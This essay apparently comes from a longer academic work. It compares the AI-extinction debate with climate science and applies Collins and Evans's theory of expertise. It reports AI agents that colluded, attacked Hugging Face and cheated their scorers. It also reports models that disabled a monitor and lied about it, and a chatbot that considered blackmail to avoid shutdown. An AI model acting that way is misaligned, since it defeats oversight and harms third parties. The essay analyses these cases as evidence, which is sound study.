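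Scholars and editors, as well as politicians, have told the public to stop listening to warnings of AI catastrophe. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". The editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today, which is an argument about priorities. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) objects to a harsher article that the *Washington Post* published a week later. The article traced the fear to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who compared it to a religion, so here a journalist was using the fear's origins to argue against it.

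### How opponents described the warnings in 2026

In January 2026, while Sacks was still in government, Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for more safety rules with giving up the race for AI dominance. By April he had left and started a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology also use the word "doomers". They accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, an AI company whose early investors included Moskovitz and Tallinn.

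After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Weiss-Blatt had made a similar argument in December 2025, after the protest group Stop AI announced that one of its founders had renounced non-violence and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Stop AI expelled him and alerted the companies. If warnings push a few unstable people towards violence, that is a serious reason to word them carefully, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The example also fits poorly with the claim that billionaires run the movement, since Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI as a poor, volunteer-run exception.

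The sums critics cite have grown. A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project claims that a network centred on Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion, according to *New York Post* coverage cited in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The foundation, under its old name, told Roytburg that much of its work concerned scientific progress, so the network's total spending would be a poor measure of what it spends on AI warnings. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* extends the funding argument to Humans First, a campaign with conservative supporters, calling it a disguised project of the effective altruist left.

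In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down. Pirate Wires (2026) responded with an article about the fortunes these employees might give to effective altruist causes once the companies go public. The argument that a foundation might buy other people's opinions doesn't fit this case, because these employees already hold the opinion and will get the money later.

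Some commentators reject warnings about AI and climate change together. *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a May column in The Spectator Australia, reviews *Chasing Utopia*, a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns about AI. The columnist first objects that systems like today's chatbots may never do more than perform particular tasks very well. He then writes that his "main reason" for doubt is that catastrophe is an "elite boondoggle". He thinks that the market for climate alarm collapsed and that Gawdat and Hinton filled the gap, because educated liberals want regulation that creates jobs for people like themselves.

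The columnist makes the debunking inference openly here and ranks it above his argument about the technology. He doubts the experts because they have an interest in regulation, but he trusts the companies because they have an interest in avoiding a disaster. He ends by saying that AI's real danger is to civil rights and that films like this one distract from it. Critical scholars make the same complaint, although nothing in the column suggests that he got it from them.

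People who warn about AI risk have invited the comparison with climate change, which will not reassure viewers who reject *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's film on global warming. The makers of *Chasing Utopia* bill it as the *Inconvenient Truth* of the digital age, and Tristan Harris hoped the documentary that Weiss-Blatt reviewed, in which he appears, would play the same part.

### Whether the warnings serve the industry

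Sacks thinks wealthy donors spread the warnings to the industry's detriment, while other critics think the industry spreads them for its own benefit. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings on smoking directly. He argues that AI executives have a new strategy of playing up future catastrophe, so that discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the companies seem able to control what they have built.

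Kayser-Bril has some evidence. The US government's 2016 documents on AI and the European Commission's 2021 documents did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret meeting like the one in 1953 is unlikely, and thinks the executives simply saw that the story worked.

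The sequence shows that the idea of extinction was new to these institutions, but not that it weakened the Act. Weiss-Blatt suggests it made the Act stricter. She credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with getting general-purpose AI into the law, and quotes the Act's lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, regretting that the bar may be too high. Both views could be partly right, since legislators can add rules for the largest models while relaxing other rules, but neither side can say what the Act would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction.

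The super PACs also weaken Kayser-Bril's argument. If the warnings were the industry's best strategy, OpenAI and Meta would hardly back committees that attack the people who give those warnings. But the companies may have changed their minds since 2023, or the warnings may help some companies and hurt others. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates do not raise the alarm to help the AI labs. He also saw a real risk that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

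By then, people who warned about AI risk expected to be accused of marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Obsolete, his message reached the public as none had before, and conspiracy theories followed.

Kayser-Bril's employer, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, takes a more careful position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to treating superintelligence as inevitable and to multiplying a guessed probability by the number of all future people, which makes any present harm look trivial. They also argue that the risk of extinction suits companies because their profits are safe if AI stays under control, and nobody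 will be left to care about profits if it doesn't.

That reasoning leaves out the case where a government believes the warning and restricts the companies, as SB 1047 would have done. But Müller and Spielkamp also trace donors and connections, including a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. They are as wary of this network as Sacks is, yet they conclude that governments should hold AI companies to stricter account. So these connections do not by themselves support deregulation.

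Lee Vinsel, an American STS scholar, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts companies' hype about a technology but presents its supposed power as a danger rather than a benefit. People can use the term as a ready-made reason to discount warnings. That reason is fair when a warning depends on the companies' marketing claims.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, makes much the same charge without using the word. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, attended a conference on the dangers of AGI. He describes the people there as well-meaning but thinks their language does harm. In his view, officials who hear that today's systems are six to ten years from superhuman ability may trust those systems now with jobs the systems can't do reliably. Saying that a model schemes also makes it harder to notice that a company set the model's goals.

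He offers no measurements of either effect, and his sense that the machines are "hopelessly stupid" comes partly from his art, which explores their glitches. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. The charge of criti-hype doesn't apply to a warning that cites this attack, because the warning is based on what a system did, but it does apply to some of the videos now reaching the public. Drew Spartz, a YouTuber, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put strong pressure on the model before it behaved that way.

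### Headlines and public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

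In all three studies, participants rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. Headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of whether AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. In the June study, which measured everything together, people still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them.

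The effect on concern about present harms was less consistent. In February the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause such harms by 0.18 points. In June the rise was only 0.12 points, and it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having preregistered 69 hypotheses, since with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. In May the headlines lowered the importance people gave to present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Critics had predicted this distraction effect, but after the correction it fell just short of significance. The larger June sample showed a small change in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

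Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more guarded claim than their title. People answered soon after reading a few headlines, so the experiments don't show what months of coverage would do. They also didn't measure what politicians spend time or money on. The results bear on Sacks's argument. A few headlines can raise fear of catastrophe, so a well-funded campaign might too, but the experiments give little support to the idea that such fear spreads into a general distrust of AI.

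The study does not test whether deconstructing expertise makes people dismiss warnings. None of its groups read headlines about the experts' donors, friendships or careers, so no participant saw a critique of the kind Sacks used. Its questions also don't separate dismissal from disagreement.

Opinion polls don't show whether Sacks's attack on the donors changed the public's view of the risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2026 NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their opinion of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. The attack evidently hadn't made AI popular, but people can dislike AI without believing the experts who warn about it. Sacks's post can't have caused the public's low concern about extinction, because Hoes and Gilardi had found it the year before.

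A suitable experiment would give all participants the same warning from eminent researchers. One group would read nothing more, and a second would also read an accurate account of who funds those researchers. A third would read that account and an equally accurate one of who funds the doubters, and a fourth would read a technical rebuttal of the warning. Participants would then say how probable they think the danger is and, separately, whether the government should pay anyone to investigate it. If the account of the researchers' funders reduced support for an investigation more than the technical rebuttal did, many people would be reacting as the invented official did. If adding the account of the doubters' funders removed the effect, the problem would be that only one side's funding had been examined.

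## How far the AI dispute resembles the climate dispute

An experiment like that could show whether people who read about AI experts' funders react as the invented official did. It could not show how much their reaction would cost, because that depends on how good the warnings are. Some writers on AI safety take the answer from climate change. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The evidence already supported the warnings about global warming when Luntz and others set out to make people doubt them.
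2. The evidence supports warnings of AI catastrophe in the same way.
3. So scholars who deconstruct AI risk expertise may do the harm that Latour feared his field had done over the climate.

The claim about global warming was true in 2003. The claim about AI is harder to judge, because a warning can deserve attention on weaker evidence than climate scientists had by then. Five questions help compare the two disputes: how much specialists agree, whether anyone has measured the effects, whether anyone has tested the mechanism, whether outsiders can check the evidence, and who benefits from doubt.

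### Agreement among specialists

In 2004 Naomi Oreskes, who later co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt*, published a review of 928 research papers on climate change from the previous decade. None disputed that people were warming the planet, though about a quarter took no position.

AI researchers are nowhere near the level of agreement found among climate scientists. The best-known evidence of what they think comes from a survey run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Later writers mostly cite the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes. It covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and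 a mean of 16.2 per cent across 1,321 answers, so a minority must have given very high figures.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more. The researchers worded the question in several ways, which probably explains the range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that individual estimates run from effectively zero to near certainty, but still concludes that the danger deserves "serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction". That seems fair, since people would not ignore a 5 per cent chance of disaster from a bridge or a vaccine. However, the reliability of these estimates is doubtful, because expertise in a field such as image recognition does not give researchers special knowledge of how civilizations end.

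The answers also depend on who is asked. Among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who had chosen to come, the mean answer before the event began was 50.5 per cent.

AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is a report that governments requested after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries, contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some find extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio warns of these dangers himself, so it is hard to attribute his report's account of the disagreement to bias.

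In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimists with pessimists, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other on existential risk, against 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. The two sides rarely differed over current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

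The guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of specialists, and software did most of the sorting. Still, the finding marks a real difference from the climate dispute of 2003, when sceptics disputed measurements scientists had already made. More data on today's AI systems would not by itself settle an argument about future ones.

### Whether doubters know the arguments

Someone defending the comparison with climate can reply that many AI researchers have never studied the case for worrying. Field (2025) offers evidence for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and asked the 111 who took part how well they knew several terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to protect itself. Only 21 per cent knew it well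 or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

The people who knew the term best were the least likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field found a similar pattern with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. He suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

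The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking AI risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. It also doesn't show that the knowledge changed people's opinions, because people who worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Similarly, people who can define the terms of homeopathy probably trust it more than people who can't.

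Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. Their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Even a group that small can produce part of a weak correlation if its members know every term and worry a great deal. Field acknowledges that the sample was small and that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. He also found that the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so either side could be criticised for lacking knowledge.

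Field had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the warnings should have had some effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

Of his participants, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both statements. He doesn't dwell on this overlap, but it may be his most useful result, because it shows that some people disagree with the stronger warnings without dismissing the risks.

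### Measured effects and tested mechanisms

By 2003 scientists had measured both the cause and the effect of global warming. Instruments in Hawaii had recorded rising carbon dioxide since 1958, and thermometer records showed that the world had warmed by about 0.6 degrees Celsius during the twentieth century. The physicist John Tyndall had shown in the laboratory in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

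Climate scientists had also made forecasts that could have proved wrong. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, cites an assessment of 17 climate models published from 1970 onward. All 17 projected warming, and 10 projected a rate consistent with what was later observed. The essay contrasts this record with AI researchers' history of promising too much. A 1973 review found British researchers disappointed with 25 years of work, and a Japanese project that cost $850 million fizzled out in 1992.

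This history is a good reason to distrust the dates AI researchers predict. It is less relevant to how a very powerful AI would behave if somebody built one, and the field no longer falls short of its predictions so reliably. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could dependably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. The essay's better point is that climate scientists project a process they can already observe, whereas the extinction claim depends on machines unlike any that exist.

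Researchers have tested some of the early steps in the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The experiment shows how training can produce a goal nobody intended. In other tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it.

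No experiment has tested the later steps, in which an AI improves itself far beyond human ability and defeats every attempt to stop it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's abilities would grow into a loss of control. So the mechanism behind the modest claim about AI agents has good experimental support, but the one behind the extinction claim is partly tested and partly conjecture, which is a larger gap in the evidence than climate science had in 2003.

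### What the break-in at Hugging Face shows

There are now also measured effects for the claim that agents do harm by exceeding their permissions. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing large numbers of agents on tasks that involved exploiting software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it. In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway.

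Nobody can now reasonably say that such harm occurs only in the laboratory. The attack also makes part of the February report look out of date, because Bengio and colleagues wrote there that agents could not operate on their own for long, and five months later hundreds of them coordinated for days. But the attack doesn't show how often agents do this. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has documented 44 incidents of agents defying users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. These incidents show that the attack was not a freak event, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period.

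The claim that people will lose control of AI and that very many will die has less support. Bengio and colleagues say a loss of control would require AI systems that have sufficient abilities, tend to use them against people, and are in a setting that lets them do so. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of all three on a small scale. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement on what safety researchers should study, defines loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended. Where the investigators saw agents planning to falsify their records, the agents aimed to fool the scoring software rather than people.

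The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. These questions matter most for the claim about mass death, but they were outside the investigation's agreed scope.

The attack might not have surprised someone who thinks mass death very unlikely. He might say that if a company gives thousands of capable agents impossible tasks and a scorer to satisfy, some will cheat, and that this is a familiar kind of engineering failure. Someone who fears the worst would have expected the same thing. The attack is therefore not decisive evidence for either view, though it should raise estimates of the chance of mass death somewhat, because it shows abilities that doubters had thought were further away.

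The attack is even weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and nothing they did showed that AI could do without the people who supply its power and chips. The attack is relevant to the checkpoints argument, the argument that people will notice trouble in time. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Either nobody noticed for two months, or somebody noticed and did not do enough to prevent the attack.

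### Who can check the evidence, and who gains from doubt

Outsiders have checked the evidence for global warming, including some who expected to find it wrong. The American physicist Richard Muller distrusted the temperature records, so he and his colleagues rebuilt them, partly with money from a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch, and found the same warming.

The check on the Hugging Face attack was less independent than that. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days. They took no payment, but they depended on OpenAI for the records, and the company could remove anything that was not already public. They say they noted any important removals. They had too much material to read, so they gave most of it to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

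METR and Redwood also belong to the community that has warned about this sort of behaviour for years. But the central fact doesn't depend on their word, because OpenAI has admitted it, and a company has little reason to invent a break-in by its own products at another firm. Anyone can check the logic of the extinction claim, but nobody can test it against records, as Muller tested global warming against thermometer readings.

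The AI dispute only partly resembles the climate dispute in who gains from doubt. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares the AI industry to tobacco and oil companies that denied dangers they knew about. He argues that people whose salaries, reputations and shares depend on AI cannot judge its safety impartially. They do have something to lose from regulation. But some heads of AI companies have signed the warnings, whereas no oil executive in 2003 was telling the public that oil might cause human extinction. The industry's interest, like the donors', also doesn't settle who is right.

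### Climate science in 1979

It may be unfair to compare AI with the climate science of 2003, which had decades of research behind it. A better match could be 1979, when the White House's science adviser asked the American National Academy of Sciences to assess what carbon dioxide would do to the climate. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney met for a week and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees Celsius.

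The committee got the range from the models of two research groups and its own judgement of how wrong those models might be. Nobody had yet detected the warming, and the committee thought the oceans might delay it for decades. The report's foreword warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

Charney's 1979 warning was warranted, although its upper figure was three times its lower one and its main effect could not yet be observed. A warning can therefore deserve attention before anyone has measured the effect it predicts. By that standard, the claim about AI agents is better supported than Charney's was, because the harm has already begun.

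The extinction claim has weaker support than the warming estimate. Other physicists could run the equations behind the range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, but nobody can derive the AI researchers' median of 5 per cent from anything. Charney's committee also searched for an overlooked effect that would reduce the warming to almost nothing, and found none. AI researchers still disagree about whether such an obstacle exists for superintelligence, which might be the physical limits on computing, the need for human labour, or monitoring that works.

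A bolder comparison is with James Hansen, who had built one of the two models and told a US Senate committee in 1988 that he was 99 per cent sure the warming was not chance variation in the weather. Some of his colleagues thought he had gone beyond the evidence, but later measurements proved him right. People who warn about AI may well see themselves in Hansen. They could also be compared with Paul Ehrlich, a distinguished biologist who reasoned from real trends when he wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s. Famines on that scale never came. Anyone who picks Hansen as the precedent for AI does so knowing that he turned out to be right. A fair comparison would cover all the warnings that had reached the same stage, including those that proved wrong.

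Suppose a sociologist had studied Charney's committee in 1979. She could have reported that a government office had commissioned the work, that nine men who mostly knew one another had done it in a week, and that they had used their judgement to widen the range of estimated warming. All of this would have been accurate, and an oil company's lobbyist could have quoted it to suggest that the committee had made up its estimate.

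A fair study would also have explained why the scientists believed in the warming. Laboratory experiments had shown that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and that result didn't depend on who sat on the committee. The study would have listed what the scientists had measured, what they had only calculated and what they were still guessing. It would have done the same for scientists who expected little warming, without predicting who would turn out to be right.

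Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues eventually wrote something like this in *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998). They asked why the range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees had survived for two decades while the science behind it changed a great deal. They found that the fixed range helped hold scientists and policymakers together, which doesn't make the range wrong.

The harm a study can do also depends on when it appears. Luntz was trying to keep a question open that scientists had nearly settled. In 1979 the size of the warming really was uncertain, and a sociologist could have truthfully said so. Someone could still have used her study to delay research or policy, and the delay would have mattered, but it would not have hidden a settled answer. The AI dispute today is closer to the 1979 case, because "experts disagree about extinction" is accurate. The harm to worry about is that an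 official hears it and stops investigating the risk.

### Whether to call the doubters deniers

Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He adapted the wording from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. The definition depends on a consensus, but the one he describes exists mainly within the AI safety community. He argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts to consult on risk because building AI doesn't qualify anyone to judge its safety, just as an expert on cement may know nothing about emergency exits.

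He has a point, because climate science also discounts the opinions of physicists who have never studied the climate. But people usually become climate scientists for reasons unrelated to alarm about the climate, whereas many join the AI safety community because they are already worried. The AI safety community's agreement is therefore weaker evidence of danger.

Yampolskiy says that denying the risks of existing AI systems is "pure denialism", but he calls doubt about future superintelligence scepticism, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist. So by his account, the comparison with climate denial doesn't extend to the claim about extinction.

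Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, draw the line differently. For them a denialist dismisses the danger, while a sceptic accepts some danger, doubts its extent and wants more research. This is close to the difference between dismissal and disagreement, and would be helpful if they stuck to it. But they then sort the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", deciding that the sceptics are mistaken before explaining why. The early sociologists of fluoridation treated its opponents the same way.

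The label would apply to people such as Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers who answered the 2023 statement on extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and say it should not rank with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as a global priority. They also make the checkpoints argument, adding that automating everything AI needs from people would take many visible steps. They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, which is possible and deserves some research but not a large share of the world's attention.

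They accept that flawed AI could kill millions, for instance if it controlled nuclear weapons, and they want some research on extinction to continue, so they are disagreeing rather than dismissing the risk. Their objection to the climate analogy is also reasonable, since they think that climate change is happening and that there would be warning signs before AI caused extinction.

In his best reply, Yampolskiy compares the sudden arrival of superintelligence to the Earth warming by 100 degrees in a week. If it would arrive that fast, people who wait for the kind of evidence climate scientists have will get it too late to use. But the two sides also disagree about the speed, and someone could argue that no evidence would arrive in time for any disaster they can imagine. Both sides can cite the July attack. A serious but limited failure did come before any catastrophe, as Blake Richards and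 colleagues would expect, but OpenAI's agents had been breaking the rules for two months before the attack.

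## What the third wave of science studies recommends

An official deciding whether to pay for AI safety tests has to choose whom to listen to while specialists still disagree. Bloor's symmetry rule doesn't help, because he wrote it for explaining beliefs, not for acting on them. Collins and Evans (2002) address this problem in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They start from the fact that governments have to decide faster than scientists can agree, and ask why anyone should give scientists' advice special weight if, as STS had argued for thirty years, scientists have no special access to the truth.

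Collins and Evans argue that scientists have expertise, which a person gets by working for a long time among specialists. They treat it as real, not just a label that institutions hand out. Having it is different from being right, since experts can be wrong and other people can be right by luck. This position was surprising for Collins, who had spent the 1970s and 1980s showing how hard it is to separate science from politics.

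### From legitimacy to extension

Collins and Evans divide the history of their field into waves, and they apologise for caricaturing it. In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists took the success of science for granted. People assumed that good scientific training let someone speak with authority on their own subject and often on others, and advice travelled from the top down. The second wave began in the early 1970s and includes Bloor's work. Its researchers showed that experiments and theories never settle a dispute by themselves, and that people without degrees sometimes know things that official experts have missed.

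The second wave solved what Collins and Evans call the problem of legitimacy. Decisions that a small certified elite makes in private lose public support, and the second wave gave reasons for consulting more widely. But it set no limit on who should be consulted. If expertise is only a label, a government has no grounds for preferring an epidemiologist's view of a vaccine to a newspaper columnist's. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension, and the third wave is their attempt to solve it while keeping the second wave's findings. They acknowledge that secretive experts are still the more common problem in practice.

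Colleagues who read drafts objected that nobody can tell who the real experts are until a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that politicians have to pick experts before then anyway, so people who study knowledge for a living may as well help them. They justify giving specialists the last word on specialist questions by saying "this is the kind of society we like", and don't claim to prove it. That is honest, but it won't persuade people who prefer a different kind of society.

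### Experts with and without certificates

The main distinction comes from fieldwork such as Collins's study of the search for gravitational waves. A sociologist who goes to study physicists begins with no expertise in physics. After some years she may have interactional expertise, the ability to talk with the physicists about their work and follow their arguments. She will rarely gain contributory expertise, the ability to do the work herself.

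Collins and Evans use the distinction to reinterpret a famous case. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists told the sheep farmers there what to do. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the farmers knew a lot about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, and that the scientists ignored them. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers were a small group of specialists without certificates, so the case doesn't prove that the public in general has expertise, as many readers thought. They say the scientists should have learned enough of the farmers' language to use what they knew. If London financiers had bought the farms the day before the accident, they would have gained an owner's right to be consulted, but the farmers would still have had the expertise.

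Sometimes the scheme recommends less public involvement. In 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train into a flask built to carry nuclear fuel, in front of television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said of the public, "If they're not convinced by this they won't be convinced by anything." Other experts noticed that the board had taken the wheels off the wagon and that there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or rails could have made the crash worse. Someone watching a video of a chatbot that considers blackmail in a laboratory test is in much the same position as the television audience, because the prompts that led up to it are hard to see. The same is true of someone watching a company demonstrate that its chatbot is polite.

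Collins and Evans's category of referred expertise also matters for AI. It is expertise that a person carries over from one specialism to a related one, as when a former physicist manages a physics project outside her own field. But they argue that scientists have "nothing special to offer" on public questions outside their specialism, and should count as ordinary citizens on those questions.

Discrimination is the ability to judge experts without understanding their science. People use it when they ask whether a speaker has been reliable before, contradicts himself or stands to gain. The invented official was trying to do this when he looked at the donors behind the warnings, and Collins and Evans would count it as a legitimate skill. But they think it matters most for recognising when mainstream scientists have agreed for all practical purposes. Most newspaper readers, for example, know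 that scientists have reached this kind of agreement about cold fusion. Scientists have not reached it about AI extinction, and information about donors is no substitute for it.

### Who knows what about AI

The 2002 paper mentions that Collins took sides in the controversy over AI, using what he knew about knowledge, rather than studying it from outside. In his book *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), written before ChatGPT, he argued that computers could not use language as people do without becoming part of human society, and that the pressing danger was people deferring to machines that misunderstood them. A reader can reject this view of computers and still use his classification of experts. He and Evans did not apply that classification to warnings of catastrophe in 2002, and they might not accept every result of applying it.

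*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) came close to applying the third wave's recommendation. It follows public warnings about AI by famous scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, and traces their effect on government documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. It calls these people "expanding experts" because they were experts in other fields, and finds that AI experts were mostly absent from the debate. Galanos's talk *AI hype and experts* (2019) names Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, and questions the expertise behind the data in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

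The third wave plainly supports the criticism of Hawking, since knowing about black holes doesn't qualify anyone to judge computer programs. The same test applies to famous people who offered reassurance, such as Steven Pinker, a psychologist, and Marc Andreessen, who once wrote software but now invests in it.

Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking. By 2023 this was happening, and Hinton and Bengio were among those warning about AI risk. Anyone who had dismissed such warnings in 2018 because they didn't come from AI experts now needed another reason. Hinton and Bengio brought contributory expertise in how neural networks learn, but LeCun, who disagrees with them, has just as much. Collins and Evans expect such disagreements, which don't show that either side lacks expertise.

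How much any of these people knows depends on the claim. On the claim that AI agents do harm by exceeding their permissions, model builders, alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and security engineers who deal with the break-ins all have contributory expertise. Some of the self-taught people who get chatbots to break their rules probably have it too, since Collins and Evans list computer hackers among the uncertified experts whom companies would rather not hear from. A philosopher who has talked at length with the people running the tests may have interactional expertise, and could notice if they were using the word "goal" in two senses. A famous physicist who hasn't had such conversations has no expertise here. An STS scholar who has done fieldwork in an AI laboratory has interactional expertise in AI and contributory expertise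 in the related question of how organisations come to trust a test.

The claim that people will lose control of AI and that very many will die spans far more subjects. The model builder knows how an AI might come to resist correction, and the alignment researcher has probably thought about it for longer. Neither is likely to know how an electricity grid, an army or a hospital system would cope with an attack. They resemble the government scientists in Cumbria, who understood radioactivity but not sheep, while the people who run grids and hospitals resemble the farmers. The philosopher can check whether each step of the argument follows, which is contributory expertise in a small but necessary part of the question. A physicist who had worked on reactor accidents might have some referred expertise, and an STS scholar who had studied accidents would know how managers come to ignore warnings.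 Few of these people have published together, which is one reason to treat any single expert's estimate cautiously.

### Expertise in an event that has not happened

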